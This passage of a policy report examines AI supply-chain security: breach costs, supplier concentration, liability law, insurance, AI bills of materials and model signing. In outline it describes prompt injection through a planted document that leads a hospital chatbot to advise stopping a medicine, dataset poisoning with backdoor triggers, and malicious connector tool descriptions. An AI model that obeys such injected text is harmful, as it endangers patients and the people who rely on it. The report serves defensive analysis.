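The ceiling rises tenfold, but the best level of spending only a little more than triples, because the first few million dollars remove most of the risk. When the supplier ignores its customers' losses, it saves $3.4 million but adds about $13 million to total expected losses, and its customers bear nine-tenths of that increase.

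The 1/e rule does not hold for every breach function. In 2006 Jan Willemson constructed one that met Gordon and Loeb's original conditions but justified spending up to 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed the conditions slightly, the figure rose to nearly 100%. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) credits Baryshnikov and Lelarge with proving that the rule holds if the breach function is log-convex, which roughly means that each dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Some security measures don't meet this condition. For example, requiring a physical device to approve releases may achieve almost nothing until the requirement covers every account that can approve one.

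The model also treats security as a single decision with a fixed threat. The 2025 paper extends it because real attacks come in clusters, and the 2022 paper models both sides because attackers respond to what defenders do. If attackers move on to easier victims, some of one firm's spending only shifts attacks to other firms, and firms could spend too much. The model also assumes that a firm cares only about average losses, whereas a hospital that could not survive a large breach would sensibly pay more to avoid one.

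A more practical objection is that nobody knows *p* or *S(z)* for an AI product, so the model is a poor tool for setting a budget. It is more useful for explaining why a supplier spends less when other people bear the losses, and that conclusion doesn't depend on 1/e.

### Losses on record

The best-known figures come from IBM, which sells security services. Its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at a record $4.99 million, up 12% in a year. Attacks that reconstruct sensitive training data from a model cost about $6 million on average. The previous edition, *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), found that breaches through a vendor or supply chain cost $4.91 million, almost as much as those by malicious insiders, the most expensive kind. Security incidents involving AI most often began in the AI supply chain, through compromised apps, plug-ins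 or connections between programs. Of these, 60% compromised data and 31% disrupted operations.

We can't use these averages to estimate the *p* in Gordon and Loeb's model, because all 602 organisations in the 2026 study had suffered a breach, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The figures also mainly measure costs to the organisation itself, such as investigation and lost business. In the example above, they would cover the $10 million and very little of the $90 million. Yet customers' personal information was the most commonly compromised data, appearing in 52% of breaches, as eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* notes. Most of the AI incidents came from familiar weaknesses in logins, interfaces and cloud settings, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, so much of the loss may be fairly cheap to prevent.

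The March attack on LiteLLM shows that losses can spread beyond a compromised product's direct users. The attack affected 434,000 software pipelines, according to the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026). One victim was Mercor, a $10 billion start-up that recruits experts to produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that the extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Contractors then filed at least seven class actions over exposed information that included biometrics and screenshots of their computers, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). These contractors had chosen to work for Mercor but had no say in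 the use of LiteLLM or of the security scanner through which attackers reached it.

An attack on a supplier can also cut people off from services. In June 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 procedures, and one of them later found that a delayed blood result had contributed to a patient's death. A hospital that bought its scan-reading or triage from an AI company would be exposed in the same way, though the Synnovis attack did not involve AI.

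An automated system can hurt people by making wrong decisions, even when no one has attacked it. Between 2013 and 2015, a system that Michigan had bought to detect unemployment fraud wrongly accused about 40,000 people. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022, or about $500 for each person accused. Anyone who tampered with such a system could do similar damage, and the victims would have had no say in which supplier the state chose.

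### Dependence on a few suppliers

Customers can penalise a supplier for poor security by switching to another, but only if they have alternatives. In *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, a summary of their study for the Bank for International Settlements, Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025) find that Nvidia has over 90% of the market for specialised AI chips, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have nearly three-quarters of the cloud market. More than 300 large general-purpose models exist, but only a handful of firms produce them. Fees for moving data out of a cloud and software that works only on that cloud make switching expensive. A hospital that is unhappy with its cloud provider's security may therefore have only two realistic alternatives and no power to negotiate with either.

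Some of these ties have loosened. Gambacorta and Shreeti describe OpenAI as bound to Microsoft's cloud, but it has since signed deals with several of Microsoft's competitors. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) finds that the big listed American AI companies operated in an average of two of the chain's five layers in the early 2000s and now operate in three or four. It recommends that authorities monitor dependencies across the whole system.

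The danger of a shared AI supplier is that many customers can fail at once. Imagine 100 hospitals, each with its own AI supplier and a 1% chance of a serious outage in a given year. On average, one hospital a year has an outage, and its neighbours can take its patients. If all 100 use the same supplier, the average is still one a year, but all the hospitals fail together, on average once every 100 years. The same arithmetic applies to water companies and electricity grids. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) warns of similar single points of failure among companies that supply data for AI.

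Large suppliers spread the cost of a security team over many customers, and a big cloud company is probably safer than a typical small hospital's server room. Each hospital may be right to choose the big company, but the health system as a whole becomes more fragile when many of them do.

A business can also lose access to a supplier's model without any attack. According to the consultancy Control Risks, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Raconteur points out that once a bank has built a model into its main processes, replacing it is harder than replacing ordinary software. A business that wants a working backup has to pay for it in advance, and a supplier has little reason to make switching easy.

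### Product liability in the European Union

Liability law can move losses back to the supplier. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product, and its preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, as the legal information service DataGuidance notes.

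Suppose an attacker plants a false document where a hospital's chatbot will read it, and the chatbot then tells a patient to stop taking a medicine. If the patient falls seriously ill, she can claim compensation from the chatbot's seller without showing that the seller was negligent. She has to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and that the defect caused her illness. The seller is also responsible for defects in components it built into the product, including the language model it rents. She can sue the model's developer too if the model was defective. The seller can't reduce what it owes her by blaming the attacker or pointing to its terms of use.

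The directive also makes proof easier. If the patient presents a plausible case, the court can order the seller to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume the product was defective if the seller refuses. The court will also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her illness, is likely. The seller can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

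Two of the seller's arguments look particularly strong for AI. The seller escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, which might well be true of a carefully hidden backdoor. For prompt injection, the seller could argue that no product is immune and that patients are not entitled to expect immunity. This argument seems weaker if the seller gave the chatbot access it didn't need.

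The directive does not cover many losses. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of non-professional data. If businesses bore the $90 million of losses in the earlier example, they could not recover any of it from the supplier under the directive. A leak of patient records is not a loss or corruption of data, so the patients would normally have to rely on data protection law. Open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a product is still responsible for that product.

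Countries also have to write the directive into national law by 9 December. By September only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at Reed Smith. Twelve more had drafts, and five had made no publicly known progress. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't use the directive directly against a company, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it where they can. Finland plans to deny manufacturers the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, and Finland and Sweden have dropped "excessive" from the test for difficulty of proof. Lanphear and colleagues expect claimants to seek out the most favourable country to sue in.

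The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people bring claims based on a company's fault, but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026 the European Parliament split over reviving the idea. Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a new law to cover testing and development too. The Product Liability Directive does not cover a model that breaks into another company's computers before it is put on the market or into service. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei about such gaps and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among so many suppliers. The Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied in Parliament that Europe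 already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. Parts of that Act do not yet apply, so it is hard to know how much a liability law would add.

### Contract and negligence in the United States

In the United States, the contract between buyer and supplier usually determines who bears a business loss. Software contracts commonly disclaim most warranties and cap what the supplier owes, often at about a year's fees. Courts in many states also apply the economic loss rule, which prevents a buyer from recovering purely financial losses in negligence if the contract could have covered them.

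A contract's liability cap can determine who bears most of the loss when a supplier's software fails. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines said the failure cost it more than $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract limited the company's liability to single-digit millions. If the cap held, CrowdStrike would pay at most about 2% of what Delta says it lost. In May 2025, a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue a claim of gross negligence, which such caps often do not cover.

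People without a contract face other obstacles. In federal court they have to show a concrete injury, and since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a risk of future harm alone is not enough to claim damages. This matters to Mercor's contractors, some of whom may never learn whether anyone misused their data. Hausfeld, the law firm behind one of their lawsuits, says in *Mercor Data Breach* that the breach involved possibly several terabytes of data, some of it highly sensitive. A court may well hold Mercor responsible for guarding that data, but it is less clear that the contractors could recover anything from LiteLLM's developer, with which they had no dealings.

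American courts have also been reluctant to treat software as a product, a classification that would let injured people sue without proving negligence. That may be changing. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, but the parties later settled, so no higher court ruled on the question.

### What insurers will cover

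Insurance spreads losses, and it can also encourage security if careful customers pay less. But an insurer, like a hospital buying an AI system, can't easily see which supplier is careful. Shared suppliers also make losses harder to spread. An insurer can cope if one customer in a thousand has a bad year, but if all thousand rely on one model, they may all claim in the same week. In November 2025 an executive at the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's mistake.

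Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for any use of AI. A hospital with such an exclusion in its policy would have to bear any loss caused by its chatbot, buy separate cover or persuade the chatbot's seller to accept the risk.

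Specialist policies have begun to fill gaps in insurance for AI failures. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for legal claims over AI tools that perform worse than expected. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, links insurance for AI agents to an audit against its own security standard. Such an audit could help both buyers and insurers recognise a careful supplier. But these insurers have few past claims on which to base premiums, and past losses are a poor guide to the risk of a failure that affects every customer at once.

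### The case for compulsory rules and its costs

In a 1984 comparison of liability and regulation, the Harvard economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works badly when those who cause harm cannot pay for it or are likely to escape being sued. Both problems arise in AI supply chains. The developer of a popular library could never compensate thousands of organisations, and the victim of a backdoor might never discover it. Rules that apply before any harm occurs do not depend on a lawsuit. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for software and connected devices, and justifies them partly on the ground that users lack the information to choose secure products.

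Shavell argues for liability on the grounds that companies often know more than regulators about their own risks. This is a serious objection to detailed rules for AI, since researchers have broken most published defences against prompt injection. A regulator who had required one of those defences would have improved security very little.

When the European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in 2022, it expected compliance to cost companies up to about €29 billion in total, or 2% of the affected market's turnover of €1,485 billion. It also expected the law to reduce companies' losses from security incidents by €180 billion to €290 billion a year. These forecasts come from the body that wanted the law, and they cover all connected products, of which AI is only a small part. But even if the lower savings estimate is five times too high, a single year's savings would exceed the total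 compliance cost.

Fixed compliance costs would be a heavier burden for small firms. A 2021 study for the European Commission on the planned AI Act estimated that a company would spend between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up a quality management system, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The study's typical high-risk AI system cost only €170,000 to develop. For a company with fifty such systems, the set-up cost would be about €4,000 to €7,000 per system, but a company with only one would spend more on set-up than on developing the system. Firms that already have quality management, such as many makers of medical devices, would pay much less. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, used the study's figures to predict a total cost of €31 billion over five years. The Centre for European Policy Studies, which had helped to write the study, objected that this prediction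 applied the costs of high-risk systems far too widely.

Rules can also strengthen large suppliers by making buyers cautious. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites around the time Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small vendors, so market concentration rose by 17%. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. Hospitals might react similarly to new AI rules by choosing the biggest supplier because it looks safest to a regulator. Companies that sell AI to governments raise similar concerns about particular contract terms.

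Losses from delay are harder to price. If a hospital waits six months for a safer chatbot, its patients lose any benefit the chatbot would have provided in that time, and no compliance budget includes that loss. Security measures can also delay other security measures, as LiteLLM's approval rule did.

Governments have the strongest case for requiring security measures that are cheap and protect many outsiders, such as revoking exposed keys and giving programs only short-lived, narrow access. The case is weaker for expensive paperwork whose effect on breaches nobody has measured. Governments often exempt small firms to protect them, but a software company's size is a poor guide to the damage it can spread, since a start-up with a few engineers can maintain a library that runs inside thousands of organisations. It would make more sense to base security duties on how many organisations depend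 on a product, and to have the large companies that use it help with the cost.

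## Bills of materials for AI systems

To base security duties on how many organisations depend on a product, a government would first have to find out which other products contain it. Often even the sellers of those products don't know. When attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM in March and October 2026, a hospital could have asked its chatbot's seller whether the product contained one, but a seller without a list of components would have had to search the product to find out. Many software companies now keep such a list, called a software bill of materials (SBOM), which names the packages in a product, their versions and which package depends on which. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds the models, datasets and outside services.

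### What an AIBOM contains

The seller usually writes the AIBOM with a tool that scans the product's files, then fills in by hand what the tool can't find. Suppose the seller of the hospital's chatbot fine-tuned its rented language model on two datasets and connected the result to the appointment system. A shortened AIBOM might look like this:

| Component | Version | Supplier | Hash | Other entries |
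|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | March 2026 release | Model developer | Unknown | Training data withheld |
| Fine-tuned model | 2.3 | Chatbot seller | Unknown | Made from the base model and datasets A and B |
| Dataset A: medical questions and answers | 1.4 | University, through a public repository | Recorded | Open licence, no personal data |
| Dataset B: appointment calls | June 2026 | Annotation company | Recorded | Private source, personal data |
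| Appointment connector | 1.2.1 | Open-source project | Recorded | Can read and change bookings |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. The seller can't provide a hash for either model, because the developer runs both on its own machines and never hands over the weights. A full AIBOM would also include an ordinary SBOM for the chat interface and all the packages it depends on.

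Under CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which 17 other agencies co-wrote, the seller can ship the list with the product, post it at a web address for that version, or let customers' software fetch it. The document calls for a new list with every release and prompt correction of errors. The hospital loads the lists into software that compares the components with public reports of security flaws. If a component's flaw does no harm in this product, the seller can publish a machine-readable notice saying so, which saves the hospital a needless repair.

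### When a dataset turns out to be poisoned

Researchers announce that someone has tampered with version 1.4 of dataset A, and they publish the hash of the tampered copy. The hospital's security team searches its AIBOMs for the dataset and finds it in two products, the chatbot and a tool that drafts discharge letters. The hash matches the chatbot's entry but not the letter tool's, because the letter tool's maker downloaded the dataset before the tampering. The team therefore leaves the letter tool running.

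The chatbot's AIBOM shows that model 2.3 was trained on the bad copy and that its connector can change bookings. The team cuts off the connector and asks the seller to restore model 2.2, which the hospital's saved AIBOM shows did not use dataset A. The seller then has to fine-tune the base model again on clean data, since further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. If the researchers have identified a trigger phrase, the hospital can also search past conversations for it. Without AIBOMs, the team would have spent the morning writing to every AI supplier, some of whom would have had to ask their own suppliers before replying.

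The AIBOM did not help detect the poisoning, and the hospital could act only because somebody else had found it. The search also worked only because the researchers and the seller used the same name for the dataset. Large public databases list software flaws under standard identifiers, but a poisoned dataset might well be reported in a blog post under an informal name.

### The G7 list and the two file formats

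In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of "minimum elements" for AIBOMs, following an outline from June 2025. Italy and Germany led the work, and the British and American cyber security agencies were among the publishers. The elements fall into seven clusters and supplement those for an ordinary SBOM.

| Cluster | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata about the list itself | 10 | Author, date, tool used |
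| System-level properties | 9 | Components, data flows, intended application |
| Models | 13 | Version, hash, training methods, licence |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Provenance, sensitivity, hash |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software libraries, link to a hardware list |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Robustness tests, uptime |

That makes 50 elements, although *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) counts 48. None is mandatory. The group also cautions that an AIBOM is not sufficient by itself and that organisations need to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

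The group considered an element for how much an AI system can decide on its own, but left it out because countries may handle autonomy differently, for example through safety rules. This gap is unfortunate for the hospital, because a chatbot that suggests an appointment could have almost the same list as one that cancels other people's appointments, even though a compromise of the second would be much worse.

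The two dominant file formats are SPDX (System Package Data Exchange) from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the OWASP Foundation, a software security non-profit. CycloneDX treats a model as one more component, with its documentation attached. SPDX has had dedicated sections for AI models and datasets since version 3.0, though Pepe and D'Amici (2026), in *AIGen*, report that few tools can fill them in automatically. Either format could hold the chatbot's list, and CISA advises buyers to accept both. But lists in the same format may not be comparable. Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, point out that both formats have detailed rules for describing a component but no precise rules about which components to include.

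### What a minimum is for

Allan Friedman led the American government's work on SBOMs, first at the telecommunications agency NTIA and then at CISA. In a June 2026 memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, he and Nick Leiserson welcome the G7 list but argue that suppliers can't yet fill in parts of it consistently. The G7 group's examples of "security controls", for instance, range from encryption to "administrative measures". One seller might write a paragraph and another a single word, which software couldn't compare.

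Friedman and Leiserson also object that a voluntary minimum can hardly serve as a floor, but this seems less convincing. CISA's list for ordinary software creates no new requirements either, and it replaces a 2021 NTIA list that shaped tools, contracts and laws around the world. NTIA's list had only seven data fields (CISA's has 17), so anyone could check whether an SBOM contained them. The G7 list would probably be a usable floor, even without legal force, if its elements were as clear.

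They start with nine fields for each model and nine for each dataset, such as name, version, supplier, licence and a hash or equivalent. They set aside four other dataset fields as important but too hard to standardise for now: the original sources, the earlier datasets the data came from, the country of origin, and the history of cleaning and filtering. A dataset assembled from web pages in forty countries, for instance, has no single country of origin. But after a poisoning, an investigator would most want to know the sources and earlier datasets. If somebody had copied part of dataset A into a larger collection under a new name, the hospital's search would have missed it.

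The memo describes two ways to bring AI bills of materials into widespread use. One starts with supply. Developers, buyers, researchers and officials agree on the minimum elements, as they did for SBOMs, and toolmakers build to them. Friedman and Leiserson worry that if no customer is waiting for the result, companies will treat this as an academic exercise and the talks will drag on while AI changes.

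The other begins with demand from buyers, who require each supplier to know what is in its products and to answer questions about them, in whatever form the supplier chooses. The payment card industry already requires companies to keep an inventory of third-party software components without prescribing a format. Such a rule could take effect immediately, but the hospital would have to question every supplier after every incident and trust that the records existed. If buyers instead demanded full AIBOMs before anyone had agreed on what they should contain, suppliers would have to prepare a different list for each customer and would probably lobby against AIBOMs altogether.

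Friedman and Leiserson therefore want both at once. Their model legislation gives an official 540 days to settle the elements with a working group, and another 180 days to order a change in procurement rules. In the meantime, contractors would have to keep an internal inventory good enough to assess new risks quickly. Nearly two years is a long time in AI, but the interim duty would bring much of the benefit sooner, since a supplier needs an inventory to produce an AIBOM.

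### How accurate the lists are

Governments have begun to require ordinary SBOMs rather than only recommend them. Since March 2023, American law has required makers of "cyber devices", a category of medical devices with software, to submit an SBOM before selling them. The regulator may refuse to consider an application with a deficient SBOM, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require SBOMs for software products from December 2027. The EU's AI Act does not require an AIBOM, but the technical documentation it requires includes some of the same information.

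These laws rely on the tools to produce accurate lists. Prado and colleagues tested three popular tools, cdxgen, Syft and Trivy, on 2,050 JavaScript projects and 1,276 Rust projects. They compared each list with the project's lockfile, which records the exact version of every package the project installs. In the JavaScript projects, cdxgen found 98.7% of the packages, Syft 43.8% and Trivy 32.7%. In the Rust projects, all three found at least 83%. When the researchers removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty lists.

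Most of the missing JavaScript packages were ones that developers use only to build or test a program. Syft and Trivy leave many of these out by design, though neither does so consistently. The omission is reasonable for a hospital checking whether a flaw affects its running chatbot, but it is a mistake when attackers target the build tools. LiteLLM was compromised in March through Trivy, one of its build tools, which would not have appeared in a list of what runs in the finished product.

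CISA wants buyers to be able to conclude that a flaw doesn't affect them if the faulty component isn't on the list. They can't safely do that if their tool omits packages by unstated rules. They also can't tell whose code they are running, because none of the three tools named any component's supplier. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) reports accuracy below 20% for suppliers and licences across every tool it covers. The tools are only part of the problem, because many projects never record this information.

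Errors in an SBOM carry over into vulnerability scans. *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a large study of the SBOMs that GitHub generates automatically, found that when an SBOM lacks exact version numbers, scanners either flag components that may be safe or skip components that may be vulnerable. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites an experiment by Imtiaz and colleagues in which nine scanners each examined the same application and reported between 17 and 332 vulnerable components.

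The best evidence on AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) comes from Erfan, Ryan and Rahman's *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026). They ran an open-source generator on every public Hugging Face model with more than 100 downloads, producing 97,940 AIBOMs. The generator also scored each AIBOM for completeness. The average was 54 out of 100 and the highest was 68.7, and every AIBOM received 20 points just for fields the format requires, such as a serial number. Only 39% named a dataset, and 17% mentioned technical limitations. Almost all included a description of the model, but all except 211 of these descriptions were placeholder text.

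These scores partly reflect the quality of the tool that generated the lists. The field for intended use was empty in all 97,940 lists, although many publishers describe intended uses on their model pages, so the tool presumably failed to extract the information. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction rules may have affected the results. However, even a better tool could not have recovered datasets that a publisher never named. The study also suggests that generating the lists is easier than completing them. One free program produced them all, but filling in the empty fields would take a person who knows how each model was made.

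### Trade secrets and known unknowns

Friedman and Leiserson concede that many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data as a trade secret. AIBOMs will therefore tend to be least complete for the most widely used models. Companies guard ordinary component lists too. When the US Commerce Department wrote its rule against Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars, it planned to require manufacturers and importers to file a bill of materials every year. It dropped this requirement after they objected that the information was sensitive, as Morgan Lewis recounts. Companies now certify that they have checked their supply chains, and show the department their documents on request.

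The memo proposes keeping the difficult fields and recording each gap as a "known unknown". For ordinary software, CISA further distinguishes between information that the list's author doesn't have and information that the author is withholding. These labels would matter if dataset A turned out to be poisoned, because the hospital would also need to know whether the developer had used it to train the base model. A busy analyst might take a blank entry for training data to mean no. If the entry were marked "withheld", she would know that somebody has the answer and that she should press for it, whereas "unknown" would mean that the seller never found out and that she should go to the developer directly.

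Marking information as missing does not supply it, but Friedman and Leiserson hope that a conspicuous empty field, together with pressure from buyers, will gradually change what developers disclose. That may be optimistic when only a handful of firms make the leading models, because a hospital that objects to withheld information has few other suppliers. CISA notes that buyers may treat a list as incomplete if its author withholds essential data, but a buyer must still be willing to reject the product.

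A developer may be more willing to answer a narrow question than to make a full disclosure. It could confirm or deny that it had trained on the tampered copy of dataset A without revealing anything else about its data. Friedman and Leiserson suggest something similar for European buyers who want assurance that a model's training data met privacy rules. The hospital would have to trust the developer's answer, and the developer would need good records of its own. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a system for keeping such records, which writes and signs the AIBOM automatically while the model trains so that nobody has to reconstruct it from memory later.

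### Components that change while the system runs

An AIBOM describes a system as it stood when somebody wrote the list. This works fairly well for a chatbot with a fixed model and one connector, but badly for an AI agent, which may fetch new documents, pick up new tools and start other agents that vanish when their task is done. Friedman and Leiserson accept that no AIBOM can capture what such a system is doing at a given moment.

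*MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) explains that the usual entry for a software package records too little about a connector, because a connector also presents an agent with tool names, descriptions and powers, all of which affect what the agent does. If the appointment connector ran on its author's server, the author could add malicious instructions to a tool's description, and the hospital's list would still correctly give the version as 1.2.1.

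Researchers have proposed more detailed lists. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) sketches an "agent bill of materials" that would add standing instructions, stored memory and tool servers, but it is not yet a standard and has no working tool. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) proposes software agents that watch which modules a program loads and update the list. That could work, but it would add another program with wide access to the system, and attackers have already exploited one such program, Trivy.

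Existing tools are some way behind these proposals. *AgentFlow* (2026) compares three of them on a set of agent programs. One listed 971 components and another 3,615, but neither recorded any links between components. Cisco's tool found 141 components and 22 links, mostly between agents and their models. The researchers who made the comparison have their own tool to promote, but the missing links are a real weakness. Without links, a list that includes a patient database, a letter reader and an email tool can't show whether one agent has all three, which is the dangerous combination Simon Willison described.

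Even without agents, cloud software may change several times a day. CISA acknowledges that a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm the seller and the customer, and suggests that customers' software could fetch snapshots instead. For the hospital, the seller's archive of past SBOMs may be more useful than the latest one. October's malicious LiteLLM release was on PyPI for under two hours, so a seller could have installed it at noon and replaced it by mid-afternoon, and the next day's SBOM would not have listed it.

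### Lists that nobody reads

A study of software organisations, *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025), found that producing software bills of materials (SBOMs) was among the least common security tasks, and that using other companies' SBOMs was "not yet happening". Some interviewees apparently regarded SBOMs as a formality, required by rules that nobody strictly enforced.

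The Cyber Resilience Act seems to have changed at least the first finding. ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, surveyed 334 organisations at the end of 2025 for its *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026). According to CADE Project's *ENISA report finds Cyber Resilience Act driving SBOM adoption across Europe*, 78% had started to implement SBOMs, though 44% were still running pilots or using them on a limited scale. The sample was hardly typical, since the Act directly affects 80% of the organisations, a figure from *SBOMs in 2026* (Gellynck, 2026), a blog post for a company that sells security software.

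Gellynck's subtitle goes too far in claiming that everyone is generating SBOMs and no one is using them. Help Net Security's *Software supply chains are heading for a transparency test* lists vulnerability management and supplier checks among the common uses in the same survey. But SBOMs are evidently hard to use. Only 29% of organisations received complete SBOMs from their suppliers, and 58% had trouble matching components to known flaws, according to ThreatCluster's *Aikido.Dev SBOM Adoption in 2026*.

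Defenders of bills of materials can fairly argue that they are useful even if nobody reads them on an ordinary day. Friedman and Leiserson themselves write that AIBOMs do not "in and of themselves" do much for a customer's security, and that their value lies in a fast response to bad news. By that standard, an unread list is not a waste if it works when needed. A hospital can test this at little cost by picking one component, asking each AI supplier which of its products contain it, and timing the replies.

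## Signing, scanning and testing models before use

A supplier can answer every question about its components promptly and still ship a bad model. Suppose the hospital runs a small open model on its own servers to summarise discharge letters, so that patient notes never leave the building. It downloads several large files of weights and a few small settings files. The hospital has very good tools for checking that these are the files the developer released, fairly good ones for checking that they are safe to open, and much weaker ones for finding a backdoor.

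### How a signature works

A hash shows whether a file has changed, but an attacker who replaces a model on a download page can also replace the hash printed beside it. Digital signatures solve this problem. The developer signs a list of the files' hashes with a private key, a number that only the developer holds. A hospital that downloads the model recalculates the hashes from the files it received, compares them with the list, and checks the signature with the developer's public key. An attacker who alters a file can't sign a new list without the private key.

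The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a free tool for signing models in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). A standard format followed in June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one signature covers the weights, the settings and any datasets together, so an attacker can't pair genuine weights with altered settings.

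Private keys can leak, as LiteLLM's master key did. Sigstore, another OpenSSF project, lets developers sign without keeping a key. The developer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate and records the signing in a public log. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes an experiment on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, in which the site automatically signed each model under the uploader's account.

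The hospital still has to know whose signature to expect. Mithril could have validly signed its doctored model under its lookalike name. If a hospital had then copied the expected name from the download page, the signature check would have passed.

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. To verify a model, a buyer installs the checking tool, downloads the model and its signature, fetches NVIDIA's certificate and runs one command, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. NVIDIA also recommends checking the tool's hash. The tool comes from PyPI, where attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM.

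Few programmers seem to run such checks. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied public code using Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged as unsafe. They looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files and found no sign that anyone verified where a model came from. People who use flagged models may be less careful than most, so the industry as a whole may do somewhat better.

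### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the files since the developer signed them, but it doesn't rule out earlier tampering. If an attacker poisons a dataset and the developer trains a model on it before signing the model, a hospital's signature check will still succeed, because the poisoned model is exactly what the developer released. Signed datasets have the same limitation. A university's signature shows that a developer has the university's copy, but a contributor may have poisoned that copy before the university signed it.

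Developers could sign information about a model as well as its files. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sets out maturity levels for model signing and aims for tamper-proof records about each model. OpenSSF is working with the coalition to add details such as training data sources and hardware to its format. These records would help investigators after a poisoning, but they would give no warning if the developer didn't know its data was bad when it signed them.

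A developer's signature may also not cover the file a buyer runs. A hospital with modest servers would probably run a quantized model, a smaller copy that stores each weight less precisely. Someone other than the developer usually makes this copy, so the developer's signature doesn't apply to it. The person who made it can sign it, but a dishonest person could also sign a backdoored copy.

In principle, the hospital could repeat the conversion from the signed original and compare hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of quantized models on Hugging Face and found that none included enough information to do this, because none recorded the software environment used to produce the files. When Liu and Tsai tried the conversion on four collections and supplied two missing settings themselves, they reproduced seven of eight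 files exactly. Better records would therefore make this check much more practical. They would not help if the original was malicious, because an honest conversion of a poisoned model would still produce matching hashes.

### Opening the files safely

The hospital should prefer formats that store only numbers, such as safetensors, but a model usually comes with other files. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on malicious settings files that run code while a model loads, even if the weights are unchanged. They also found that developers often switched off the protections in their loading software or relied on permissive defaults. The hospital should not run any code that comes with a model until somebody has read it.

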